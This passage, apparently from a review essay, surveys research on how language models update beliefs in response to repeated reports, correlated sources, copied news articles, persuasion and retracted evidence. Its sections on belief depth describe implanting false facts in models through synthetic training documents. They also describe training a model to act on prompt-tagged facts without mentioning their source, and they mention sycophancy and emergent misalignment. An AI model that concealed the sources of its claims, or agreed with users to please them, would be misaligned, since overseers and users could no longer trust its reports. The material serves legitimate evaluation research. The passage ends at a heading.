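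The usual explanation for this effect of familiarity is processing fluency, the ease of taking something in. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Reber and Schwarz tested this without repetition. People judged statements in black print on white to be true more often than chance, but not statements in yellow print. Schmidt and Heck note that tests of this kind have given mixed results, so repetition may also work through recognition or something else.

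Relying on fluency can be justified. In *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Unkelbach (2010) start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. They use Bayes' theorem to show that fluency is a reliable cue if most of the statements a person has encountered are true. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 statements are true, and that a person has encountered 100 of the 1,000, including 80 true ones. Familiarity then has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the probability that a statement is true from 0.50 to 0.80.

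People also seem to learn how to interpret fluency, the ease with which they process a statement. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposed that people rely on fluency because, in their experience, statements that are easy to process have tended to be true. In one of his experiments, participants learned to associate easily read statements with falsehood, then applied that association to statements that were easy to process for other reasons. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* supports a similar account, because repetition should not make a claim seem more fake if fluency simply makes people think well of it.

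This defence fails wherever someone repeats claims without regard to their truth. Hasher and colleagues repeated both true and false statements, though the students had no way of knowing how the researchers had chosen the statements. An advertiser or a propagandist does something similar on purpose. A second limit comes from *Truth feels easy*. In its five experiments, with 712 participants, people found statements they knew to be true easier to read than ones they knew to be false, but when they didn't know, true statements were no easier. Ease therefore partly reflects what a person already believes, and someone who treats it as further evidence for that belief counts the belief twice.

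### One expert quoted ten times

When several sources make the same claim, a reader can make a different error, correlation neglect, by treating reports that share an origin as independent. Enke and Zimmermann studied this error in an economics paper, *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). Psychologists study a closely related effect called the illusion of consensus. In a 2019 experiment by Yousif and colleagues, people read news articles saying that a new tax policy would help the economy. Their confidence rose whether each article cited a different expert or all cited the same one.

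That experiment repeated the expert only four times. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues went up to ten in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (2025). Participants first saw two social media posts about genetically modified crops, one quoting an expert in favour and one quoting an expert against. They then saw nine more posts in favour, three at a time, each from a different news outlet. These posts each quoted a new expert for one group and all quoted the same expert for the other.

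Confidence rose about equally in both groups over the first three extra posts, then kept rising in the group that saw new experts and levelled off in the other. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, found the same pattern, with 278 people across the two experiments. So people can tell repetition from agreement, but in these experiments they did so only once the repetition was obvious. Both experiments used the same topic, on which few people hold strong views.

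The early rise is easier to defend than it looks, because the outlets' choice of expert might be informative. In earlier studies, some participants said that an expert cited by many outlets must be credible. That inference is fair if outlets look for the best expert, but poor if they look for someone who agrees with them. Connor Desai and colleagues cite a count in which 80% of 45 blogs that deny climate science relied on a single site, whose owner had done no original research.

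### What three agreeing reports are worth

Suppose a reasoner starts with a credence of 0.50 in a claim, and three reports support it, each from a process that is right 65% of the time. One report has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or 1.86, and raises the credence to 0.65. The credence should stay there if the other two reports are copies of the first, but if all three are independent, the ratios multiply to 6.4 and the credence should reach 0.86.

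Many real cases fall between these two. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) use a simple model to calculate exact answers for them. A source forms a view about the claim, and that view is right with probability a. The source then issues several reports, each of which independently misstates the view with probability e. Adjusting a and e together changes the correlation between the reports' errors while keeping every report 65% reliable.

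| Correlation | Three agreeing reports are worth | Credence, starting from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 independent reports | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 1.702 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 1.274 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.65 |

At a correlation of 0.3, a is 0.749 and e is 0.199. The probability that all three reports support the claim is

if it is true: a(1 − e)³ + (1 − a)e³ = 0.387

if it is false: (1 − a)(1 − e)³ + ae³ = 0.135

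The likelihood ratio is 2.87, which gives the 0.74. The second report provides about half as much evidence as an independent one, and the third provides less than a fifth as much. A thousand more reports would hardly raise the reader's credence. They would make her certain of what the source believes, but the source is right only 74.9% of the time, so her credence can never pass 0.749.

The arithmetic for copies holds only if people are as likely to copy a false report as a true one. Suppose a newspaper checks agency stories and reprints 30% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. A reprint then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the credence from 0.65 to 0.74, even though the text is identical. A second newspaper that reprints the story because it trusts the first one's check adds no further evidence.

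### Repeated posts and repeated tables

Bouleimen and colleagues tested four models for the illusory truth effect by repeating the same post in five feeds, with no sources or checks. The models rated statements for importance, interest and sentiment as well as truth. If repetition raises all four ratings, the cause may be a general liking for familiar things, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. The table gives the difference between ratings of repeated and new statements on a seven-point scale.

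| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows a real illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose most, while Qwen shows mere exposure. The distinction matters to someone who wants a model to imitate people, but it matters less for judging drift, since both models raised their truth ratings by about a point without any new evidence. In 2023, Griffin and others found an effect on truth alone in an OpenAI model that is no longer available. GPT-5-nano shows that that effect does not carry over to every later model, and all four models here are small.

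In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested repetition against source quality. They showed 13 open models two tables that disagreed on one detail of a fictional person, building or event, such as a date of birth, and recorded the probability of each answer. The models mostly favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. The researchers then paired a government agency's answer with a social media user's and added support for the latter in three ways.

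| Support for the social media claim | Average shift towards it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate table | 33.9 |
| Two users, both named above one table | 6.2 |
| One user, whose table appears twice | 30.0 |

A second user may provide independent evidence, but printing one user's table twice adds none. The middle row should therefore show a larger shift than the last, but its shift was smaller. Whenever the table appeared twice, all 13 models came to prefer the social media claim. They seem to have responded to how often the text appeared, and very little to how many people vouched for it.

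Telling the models that mere repetition should not influence their choice weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore their original preference. Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer with or without a repeated table, and also prompted it to consider credibility. Together, these changes cut the effect of repetition by 78% when government and social media sources conflicted. Such training could also teach a model to ignore real agreement. Testing for that would require cases where a second source is known to be independent and the model should give the shared claim more weight.

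### Copies in the news

News contains a lot of this kind of repetition. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-identical text, and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because their sample held only about 28% of the archive and many articles' near-copies fell outside it. Of 150 matched pairs they classified, 52 carried the same news agency story, 40 came from papers with the same owner, and 22 were other licensed content. Another 27 were false matches that shared only standard text, such as login notices.

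Four models then judged 80 false claims. The claims were about invented people, so the reports were almost the only evidence available. Without a report, no model accepted more than 1% of the claims.

| What the model read | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
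| Ten copies from ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three different wordings from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Ten copies, with the same note | 51% | 57% | 20% | 0% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so a high rate alone doesn't show bad reasoning. Comparing rows is more informative. Going from one report to three copies changed Llama's answer to "true" on 52 of the 80 claims and never changed it the other way. The rise for Gemini Pro could be due to chance, and Flash had little room to rise.

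Much of the effect on the two smaller models came from the number of outlets. Llama accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet, while phi4 responded to both repetition and the number of outlets. Gemini Pro responded to wording instead and accepted every claim that came in three different versions. Different wordings are slightly better evidence of separate reporting than identical ones, but they are easy to produce with a chatbot. When a note identified the versions as rewrites of one story, Gemini Pro's acceptance rate fell to 36%, while the rates for phi4 and Flash hardly changed.

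Llama and phi4 accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. The drop may have simpler causes than the suspicion of a campaign that a person might form at that point. Llama's acceptance rate also fell, to 40%, when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports, so a longer prompt may be enough to explain its drop. Length didn't affect phi4 in that test, but some of its answers were cut off before reaching a verdict. Excluding those answers, its acceptance rate after ten copies was 61%.

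A model that is told the copies share a source should treat them like a single report. No model did this consistently. Llama and phi4 ignored the note, and Flash came fairly close with three copies but went far too low with ten. Gemini Pro appears to have overreacted, falling from 64% to zero, but the forced choice between "true" and "false" exaggerates this. When Metales and colleagues also allowed "unsure", Gemini Pro chose it for 89% of the claims after one report and for all of them after three copies with the note, which is nearly the right response. Allowing "unsure" also revealed an effect of copying that the forced choice had mostly hidden, as Gemini Pro answered "true" to 11% of the claims after one report and 59% after three copies without the note.

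### Removing copies before the model reads them

Because notes work so unevenly, removing the copies may be better. Metales and colleagues simulated a stream of news in which one model approved claims for another to learn. Showing the first model only one report from each group of detected copies cut the share of copied false claims it accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points. The share of true claims it accepted fell by at most 4.2 points on average.

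Requiring two separate sources, with no model to judge the claims, did much worse. The detector caught 92% of lightly edited copies, but if it misses even one of a false claim's ten copies, that copy counts as a second source and the claim is accepted. The chance of that is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%, which is also the share of copied false claims accepted under the rule. Someone spreading a false claim can therefore get it accepted by making more copies.

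Reworded copies are harder to detect. The detector caught none of the 200 articles rewritten by phi4, and none of those rewritten by two other models. Metales and colleagues did better by comparing names, dates and figures, since a rewrite usually keeps these while a reporter working independently finds new ones. This method caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 17% of the articles in which journalists had reworked a shared source, usually adding details of their own. Comparing texts also doesn't help when two sources agree on a lie and write it up separately.

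### When counting each source once makes things worse

Another remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this with two sources of the kind used in their calculations, each issuing three reports. The prompt explained how the reports arose, including the correlation, so every case had an exact answer. The models gave a probability with and without an instruction to use only each source's earliest report. Error is the average squared distance from the exact answer.

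The first results are for reports whose errors were independent, 744 cases in all.

| Model | Error without the instruction | Error with it | Answers that matched the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.000 | 0.044 | 744 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.000 | 0.044 | 744 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.014 | 0.043 | 727 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.079 | 0.065 | 165 |

The two strongest models had the right answer and gave it up because they followed the rule in the prompt. The rule is wrong in these cases, since three reports with independent errors count as three pieces of evidence even if they are attributed to the same source. Luna, which mostly ignored the rule, was the only model to improve.

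Obeying the instruction doesn't always make a model more accurate, because a perfectly obedient model ends up with the rule's error, whatever its own error was before. Suppose a single source issues three agreeing, independent reports, so that the exact answer is 0.86 and the rule gives 0.65. A model that had answered 0.86 becomes less accurate by obeying. But if a model had stayed at its starting point of 0.50, the instruction improves its answer even by moving it only to 0.60, which matches neither the rule nor the exact answer. Luna was somewhat like this second model. Without the instruction, it often repeated the starting probability, and 164 of its 165 matches with the rule came in cases where the rule gave that same number.

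If q is the model's answer, r the rule's and b the exact one, the average errors are related by

(q − b)² = (r − b)² + (q − r)² + 2(q − r)(r − b)

For Luna, the terms are 0.065 = 0.044 + 0.034 − 0.013. The last term is negative because Luna's departures from the rule tended to be toward the exact answer, which a count of how often a model follows the rule can't show.

The same instruction can help when reports are copies. At a correlation of 1 the instruction is exactly right, and it cut Haiku's error from 0.031 to 0.001. Without it, Haiku counted three agreeing reports from one source as about 2.9 independent reports instead of one. The instruction neither helped nor hurt Opus and Sol, because they already discounted the copies correctly. Whether to give it therefore depends on both the evidence and the model.

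Some of the damage comes from keeping only each source's earliest report. If a source's reports split two to one, two opposing reports cancel, and the source should count as one report for the majority side. But the earliest report is the odd one out a third of the time, and the rule then counts the source for the wrong side. Using each source's majority verdict instead would cut the rule's error for independent reports from 0.045 to 0.019. Shao and colleagues also tried a gentler note, which said that copies add nothing but separate reports from one source may add something. It did almost no harm, but it helped Haiku with copies far less than the strict rule did.

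The near-perfect results for Opus and Sol depended on the prompt stating the correlation. In a follow-up with 998 cases, Shao and colleagues described it only in words and left out the underlying error rates. Opus matched the exact answer in 319 cases and Sol in 435, compared with all 998 before. Some loss was inevitable because the models no longer had enough information to calculate that answer. When nobody knows the exact answer, an experimenter can still compare the two prompts by scoring the probabilities from each against what turned out to be true. Over many cases, the difference in average squared error estimates the gain from the instruction.

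### Several papers from one trial

This problem also arises in medical research, because one clinical trial often produces several papers. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of erenumab, a drug for preventing migraine. The STRIVE trial produced a main report and a later analysis, and a separate trial, ARISE, produced its own report. The ARISE report adds independent evidence that the drug works, but the later STRIVE paper does not, because it describes the same patients as the main report.

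The researchers first asked GPT-5.5 which of the two added papers came from an independent study, and it answered correctly all ten times. In separate conversations, they gave it the main STRIVE report and the later STRIVE paper and asked it to assess the claim. All five times, it wrongly marked the later paper as independent corroboration. They found the same result on two other drug topics. GPT-5.5, like several of Zhang and colleagues' models, could therefore recognize a fact about its sources without using it. However, it handled exact duplicates correctly in all 45 trials across nine topics.

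In two further topics, early HIV treatment and lung cancer, Krishna and colleagues labelled each paper with its trial and told the models to combine papers by trial. GPT-5.5's error rate fell from four in five to zero in both topics, and it still gave credit to the independent trial. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B made the mistake every time, even with the labels. The study covered only five topics, and asking the same question five times only measures how stable an answer is, so these results don't show how common the error would be across medicine.

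The study also measured a label rather than a credence. A second paper from the same trial is rarely a pure copy, since it may add a longer follow-up or a result the first left out. In the sleeping drug example, a reprint of the trial report should leave the model's credence at 0.56, and an independent trial of equal strength should raise it to 0.79. A paper showing that the same patients still slept better a year later might justify 0.65. If so, a model that wrongly called that paper independent but answered 0.65 would have a better credence than one that labelled it correctly but stayed at 0.56.

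## Whether a changed answer is a changed belief

All four standards assume that a model's answers express something like beliefs. A sceptic can explain a rise from 0.30 to 0.75 without that assumption. The model may be continuing the text with a favourable verdict because such verdicts often follow enthusiastic trial reports. It may be playing a role, such as an impressed reader. Or it may be accepting the report for the sake of the conversation, as people do when someone says "suppose the trial was sound". On the sceptic's view, the model has not reasoned badly whatever number it gives, just as an actor has not reasoned badly by saying on stage that the Sun circles the Earth.

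### What a belief has to aim at

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) give a careful version of this argument in *Are Language Models Rational?* and then limit its scope. They call something irrational if it breaks norms that apply to it, and arational if no such norms apply. For example, a person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, while a toaster is arational.

Their argument starts from the idea that a false belief is defective simply because it is false. Someone who wrongly believes they are head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not. Pre-training, the first stage of a language model's training, teaches it only to predict which words come next, so an internal state does its job if it helps with prediction. A false picture of the world would do that job better than a true one if it predicted the text better. By this argument,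 a model with only pre-training has no beliefs, even if its internal states represent the world.

Most chatbots do have further training. Developers commonly ask people to rate a model's answers, then train the model towards the higher-rated ones. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if raters reward truthfulness, truth becomes part of what the model's internal states are for, so those states can be beliefs. They concede that raters can reward only what the raters think is true. Raters also reward other qualities, such as helpfulness, and a model that learned to please them by agreeing with whatever they said would fit the sceptic's description fairly well.

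The same reasoning determines whether a model ought to be coherent. Internet text contradicts itself, so a model that only imitates it has no reason to be consistent. A model that aims at truth does, because two contradictory claims cannot both be true. To extend this to degrees of belief, Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence from its token probabilities. They take the question "Is it the case that the drug works?", add up the probabilities of all the replies that assent and all those that dissent, and ignore the rest:

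credence = assent / (assent + dissent)

If the model gives a probability of 0.45 to replies like "yes" and "indeed", 0.35 to replies like "no", and 0.20 to replies like "I can't give medical advice", its credence is 0.45/0.80, or about 0.56.

This definition doesn't require the credences in a claim and its denial to sum to 1, but accuracy is a reason to make them do so. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to "the drug works" and 0.5 to "the drug doesn't work". Its total squared distance from the truth is 0.34 if the drug works and 0.74 if it doesn't. Changing the credences to 0.6 and 0.4 lowers these distances to 0.32 and 0.72, so the pair that sums to 1 is more accurate in either case.

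Hofweber and colleagues stop short of applying Bayes' rule to changes of belief. They think it is unclear what counts as evidence for a language model, and they regard fine-tuning and direct editing as things people do to a model rather than as the model's responses to reasons. Their view seems right for changes to a model's weights but less convincing for a trial report in a prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. They count what people learn from each other in conversation as evidence, and the report seems similar.

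Their definition also covers only what they call revealed belief, the belief that a model's answers express. It fails for a model that lies, and it can't distinguish a model that believes the report from one that is only pretending to.

### Belief as a tool for prediction

On another view, presented in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict its behavior. This view does not depend on what the system's internal states are for. It is harder to apply to models than to people or animals, because a model's apparent beliefs depend heavily on context and a model readily treats a description of a situation as an instruction to role-play.

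The best evidence for this approach comes from Smolin and Wilder, who found that one hidden number per case predicts capable models' answers and decisions across many prompts. They also described the same decision in three ways: as acting above a 33% probability, as a case where missing a true positive is twice as bad as a false alarm, and as a bet at 2 to 1. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was described as a bet. The strongest models showed almost no difference. Smolin and Wilder allow that a sceptic could accept these findings and still deny that the models believe anything.

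Their work also raises the question of whose belief a changed answer would reveal. They had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Two runs can therefore reach different conclusions, so a difference between them doesn't show that a belief changed in either run. A before-and-after comparison should use several runs on each side.

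The sceptic's point also matters less for some purposes. A user who asks for the probability that the drug works wants a number that the evidence supports, even if the model is only working out what to say within the conversation. The model's answer can be wrong whether or not the model has beliefs.

### Ten rounds of discussion

Geng, Chen and colleagues found in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) that long discussions can change a large share of a model's answers. They asked models a question, had them talk or read at length, then asked it again.

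In the debates, two models argued for ten rounds about 30 safety queries and 30 moral dilemmas on which they initially disagreed. One dilemma was whether a city should let street artists perform with loudspeakers and projectors while their permits were delayed. In the reading task, models summarized documents of up to 80,000 words on political topics, half of them conservative and half progressive, and then answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control.

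Geng and colleagues measured behaviour as well as opinions. They either asked the model what it would do or gave it software tools and a task. In one task the model staffed a border checkpoint, where it could list applicants, inspect their papers, and approve or deny entry. Another model, GPT-5-mini, then judged which political position the action supported. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model changed sides.

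| Model | Debate: stated view | Debate: behaviour | Reading: stated view | Reading: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 |

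GPT-5 switched sides on 54.7% of its answers, but this figure doesn't measure how far its credence fell. On a scale from 0 to 100, its answers moved an average of 29.2 points away from its starting side. When the other model used a single method of persuasion, the share of answers that switched was higher, ranging from 60.8% for appeals to values to 72.7% for facts and data.

Stated views mostly changed in the first few rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. In debates, Claude changed its behaviour more often than its stated view, while GPT-5 changed its stated view more often. Part of the difference may come from how behaviour was measured. In the checkpoint example, the model denied entry to a French business traveller without documents, and the judge counted this as support for stricter immigration controls. Someone who wants looser controls might make the same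 decision because the current rules require it. Even when a model's stated view and behaviour changed at similar overall rates, they may not have changed on the same questions.

### Which shifts could have been warranted

Many of the debate questions are about what someone should do. GPT-5 might have come to weigh free expression differently without changing any belief about the facts, just as people can switch programs in the disease problem. On the safety queries, Claude's refusals often persuaded the other model that a request could be harmful, and that is a plausible reason to change an answer. Disagreement from another capable model is also some evidence, since the researchers had picked questions on which the two differed.

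An experimenter could test how much of the shift came from the quality of the arguments by repeating the ten rounds with bad arguments for the same side, in the same tone and at the same length. A model that follows reasons should move much less. The experimenter could also replace the debate with ten rounds on an unrelated subject, to measure how many answers change anyway. The small differences between methods of persuasion suggest that the quality of the arguments may not explain much of the shift. GPT-5 switched nearly as often when its opponent cited admired leaders (64.4%) as when its opponent cited facts.

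The reading results look harder to defend. A model starting a conservative book can expect conservative arguments, so by the martingale property it should move to the right only if the arguments are better than it expected, and to the left if they are weaker. Over many books, these shifts should roughly cancel. Instead, reading consistently moved stated views towards the politics of the text. Several texts, such as *The Conservative Mind*, are well known, so their arguments were probably in the models' training data. Still, rereading an argument can help a limited reasoner, and the 14 texts might happen to be better than expected. A fairer test would have each model read a matched pair of opposing texts in both orders and check whether its final views are about the same.

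Geng and colleagues tested Grok 4 with three conservative texts and ten survey questions, and it changed 90% of its answers. When they blanked out the 10 to 200 sentences closest in meaning to each question, it still changed 83 to 90%. They conclude that the shifts come mainly from a text's overall framing rather than from specific information on the topic. But when Grok 4 read only the related sentences, it changed 77 to 90% of its answers. The related sentences and the rest of the text were each enough to produce most of the shift, so removing the related sentences can't show that they had no effect.

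### Arguing for the wrong answer

A cleaner test of persuasion uses questions with known answers. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, took 1,236 yes-or-no questions on which GPT-4o had been at least 95% confident and had a persuader argue for the wrong answer over four turns, using repetition, logic, credibility or emotion. After each turn they asked the question again and read the token probabilities. They left the question and its answer out of the conversation so that they couldn't affect later turns.

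The table gives their robustness score, the percentage of questions on which persuasion did not turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

| Model | General knowledge | Medicine | Identifying hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0 | 42.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 60.7 | 17.2 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 45.3 | 12.7 | 7.2 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 8.9 | 4.7 | 45.5 |
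| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 4.3 | 1.5 | 4.7 |

The smallest Llama made 82.5% of its answer changes on the first turn. Huang and colleagues expected that asking models to state their confidence would help, but it made them give in sooner. Training on examples of failed resistance raised GPT-4o-mini's robustness to 98.6% and Mistral's from 35.7% to 79.3%, but left the Llama models below 14%. These models are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026.

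Some movement may have been reasonable, especially in medicine. A model that is only fairly sure of an answer and can't check an invented statistic should become a little less confident. The score is also odd because a model that got every question wrong from the start would score 100, having no correct answers to lose.

Huang and colleagues regard the separate question as a way to detect real shifts in belief behind the model's polite replies. It removes the need to interpret those replies, but the persuader's messages are still in the prompt, so a model that is going along with the persuader can also do so when answering the separate question. This seems to happen in one of their conditions, where telling GPT-4o-mini that it had low self-esteem cut its robustness on general knowledge from 84.0% to 64.5%. The instruction has no bearing on whether any answer is true, and the natural explanation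 is that the model played a character who gives in easily.

### Testing how deep a belief goes

Researchers have tried to separate belief from performance by looking for the other effects a belief should have. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) use three tests of what they call belief depth. A model that believes a claim should use it in related tasks, hold to it under scrutiny, and represent it internally the way it represents genuine knowledge. For the last test, they train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones.

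Researchers implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. In the most successful method, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents that treated the false fact as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. They compared this with a persuasive prompt and with direct edits to the model's weights.

The edits did badly on every test. Both prompting and training on documents led the model to use the false temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven or estimated a bakery's maintenance budget. Only the model trained on documents usually stuck to the false temperature when the researchers told it to answer from first principles, or when another model spent four turns pointing out contradictions. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning hardly reduced belief in the implanted facts.

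Models held trained-in claims less firmly when the claims contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Saying simply that this model does or doesn't believe the law makes little sense.

Ordinary probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true, whether they came from documents or a prompt. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes to detect any difference between implanted falsehoods and genuine knowledge. These caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones that came from documents. A detectable difference doesn't prove disbelief, because the invented documents used more words of surprise than ordinary text, and the probes may have picked up traces of that.

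In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used similar tests to study role-playing directly. They had models play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, who would have accepted claims now known to be false. Prompting alone made Llama 3.3 70B identify as the character every time but barely changed how it represented truth. They also fine-tuned the model on a character's answers, and tried a deeper method that trains it on the character's principles and self-descriptions. For comparison, they tested a model with emergent misalignment, in which training on harmful advice in one area makes a model behave badly in many others.

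| Llama 3.3 70B after | Rise in probe score for false claims | Defended them when challenged | Reasoned from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a character's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

On the probe's scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. The false claims in the last row, such as denials of historical atrocities, differ from those in the other rows. Even so, models that sound equally committed to their claims clearly differ in how they represent those claims internally. The model trained on Darwin's answers often withdrew a claim while still speaking as Darwin, so it had not simply dropped the character.

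Neither kind of evidence is decisive alone. Sturgeon and colleagues note that probes may track how coherent or likely a statement sounds rather than whether the model takes it as true. The challenge test also needs a baseline, because the models trained on characters' answers defended even true statements only 65% of the time. If a model withdraws a claim when challenged, that is weak evidence that it never believed the claim.

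Depth is also different from warrant. A credence of 0.56 that rests on one small trial should stay the same after an empty "Are you sure?", but it should fall when someone presents a larger trial with the opposite result. A model that kept its answer against good evidence would do well on a test of depth but badly by every standard for updating. The useful measure of responsiveness to evidence is how differently the model responds to empty challenges and sound ones.

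### False facts in the prompt

A prompt normally produces the shallowest changes. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a model to believe any fact placed inside a particular tag. They trained Qwen3-8B on invented documents about thousands of false facts, putting the relevant fact in the tag before each document, and then tested the model on facts it had never seen.

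In this study, a response counts as belief only if the model acts on the fact and never mentions the prompt as its source. On simple questions, this belief rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The rule about sources accounts for much of the low starting rate. In a smaller comparison, the original model acted on the false fact in 30% of responses, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8%.

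The rule suits their purpose of making a model treat the fact as its own knowledge during safety tests, but it is poor for judging updates on evidence. A model that says "according to the report, 70 of 100 patients slept better" may fully believe the report, and naming the source helps the reader weigh the claim.

The new beliefs still gave way fairly easily under pressure. When a user twice insisted that authoritative sources said otherwise, the model held its position more often than the original did, but less often than models trained on a single fact. Sutradhar and Roger also used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activity into the words it points towards. When the original model processed a false fact, the lens showed words such as "false" and "incorrect". In the trained model, these words appeared no more for a false fact than for a true one. This is evidence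 against the model privately rejecting the fact, though a model that had stopped checking facts in the tag might look the same.

Further training rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag, even in its reasoning. This raised the belief rate again, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that it may have taught the model to stop mentioning the source without making it believe the fact any more strongly. A good score on a test of belief is weaker evidence of belief once a developer has trained the model to pass that test.

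### Taking the evidence back

Withdrawing evidence tests whether an answer still depends on it. If the publisher retracts the drug report because someone invented the data, the report no longer favours the claim, and the model's credence should return from 0.56 to 0.30. It should fall further if the fraud is itself evidence against the claim. If such a fraud is twice as likely when a drug is useless as when it works, the likelihood ratio is 1/2 and the credence should be about 0.18. But a model that has also read a second, independent trial should fall only from 0.79 to 0.56, because that trial still counts.

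If the report was the only support for the changed answer, a model that updates well should therefore return to 0.30. But the return alone proves little, because a model would also go back to 0.30 if it had accepted the report only for the sake of conversation, or if it treats any retraction as an order to change its answer.

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, distinguish reconsidering an answer from merely reversing it by including cases where the answer should stay the same. In their simplest task, a model must choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority, and the model picks B. The user then withdraws B's priority. The model should keep B if B also has the highest score and switch otherwise.

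The table gives the average accuracy of ten open models after the retraction, when they answered without reasoning first.

| Task | Answer should stay the same | Answer should change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 46.7% | 93.1% |
| Keeping track of events (bAbI) | 64.5% | 56.4% |
| Logical inference (FOLIO) | 30.9% | 81.3% |
| Logical inference (ProofWriter) | 28.6% | 42.3% |

Every model had chosen the right candidate before the retraction. Qwen3-14B then switched in every case where it should have, but kept its answer in only 17.1% of the cases where that was correct. Testing only the cases that required a switch would have made its revision look perfect. Brief reasoning raised the average rate of keeping the right candidate from 46.7% to 74.5%, so part of the problem is that models don't recheck the remaining evidence unless they have room to reason.

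Telling five of the models to review what remained improved accuracy on these cases by only 3.2 percentage points across the four tasks. Fine-tuning on the candidate task improved accuracy on that task by an average of 44.5 points, but on the other tasks by only 2 to 6 points. Park and colleagues leave open whether the models learned to reassess evidence or only learned the pattern of the task.

A similar design would work for the sleeping drug. After two independent trials have raised the probability to 0.79, the experimenter could withdraw one trial, both trials, or an unrelated report about another drug. A model that tracks its evidence should then answer about 0.56, 0.30 or 0.79, respectively, provided that the retractions reveal nothing else about the drug. The experimenter should also ask the same question in a new conversation that never mentions the trials. If the model's answer after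 both retractions is higher than its answer in the new conversation, that would mean the withdrawn reports still have an effect.

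## Whether resisting framing costs useful updating

The easiest way to stop enthusiastic prose or an insistent user from changing a model's answer is to make the model less likely to change its answer for any reason. That might also make it ignore good evidence, and researchers disagree about how much of this effect is unavoidable.

Some treat susceptibility to framing as a fault separate from the ability to update on evidence. They trace sycophancy to training on human ratings, where models learn to agree because people rate agreement highly. On this view, a developer could remove sycophancy without affecting what the model learns from a trial report. Shapira and colleagues argue instead that sycophancy is in-context updating that gives too much weight to a user's bare assertion. If they are right, weakening in-context updating would also make models worse at learning from good evidence.

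### Who makes the claim and who sees the answer

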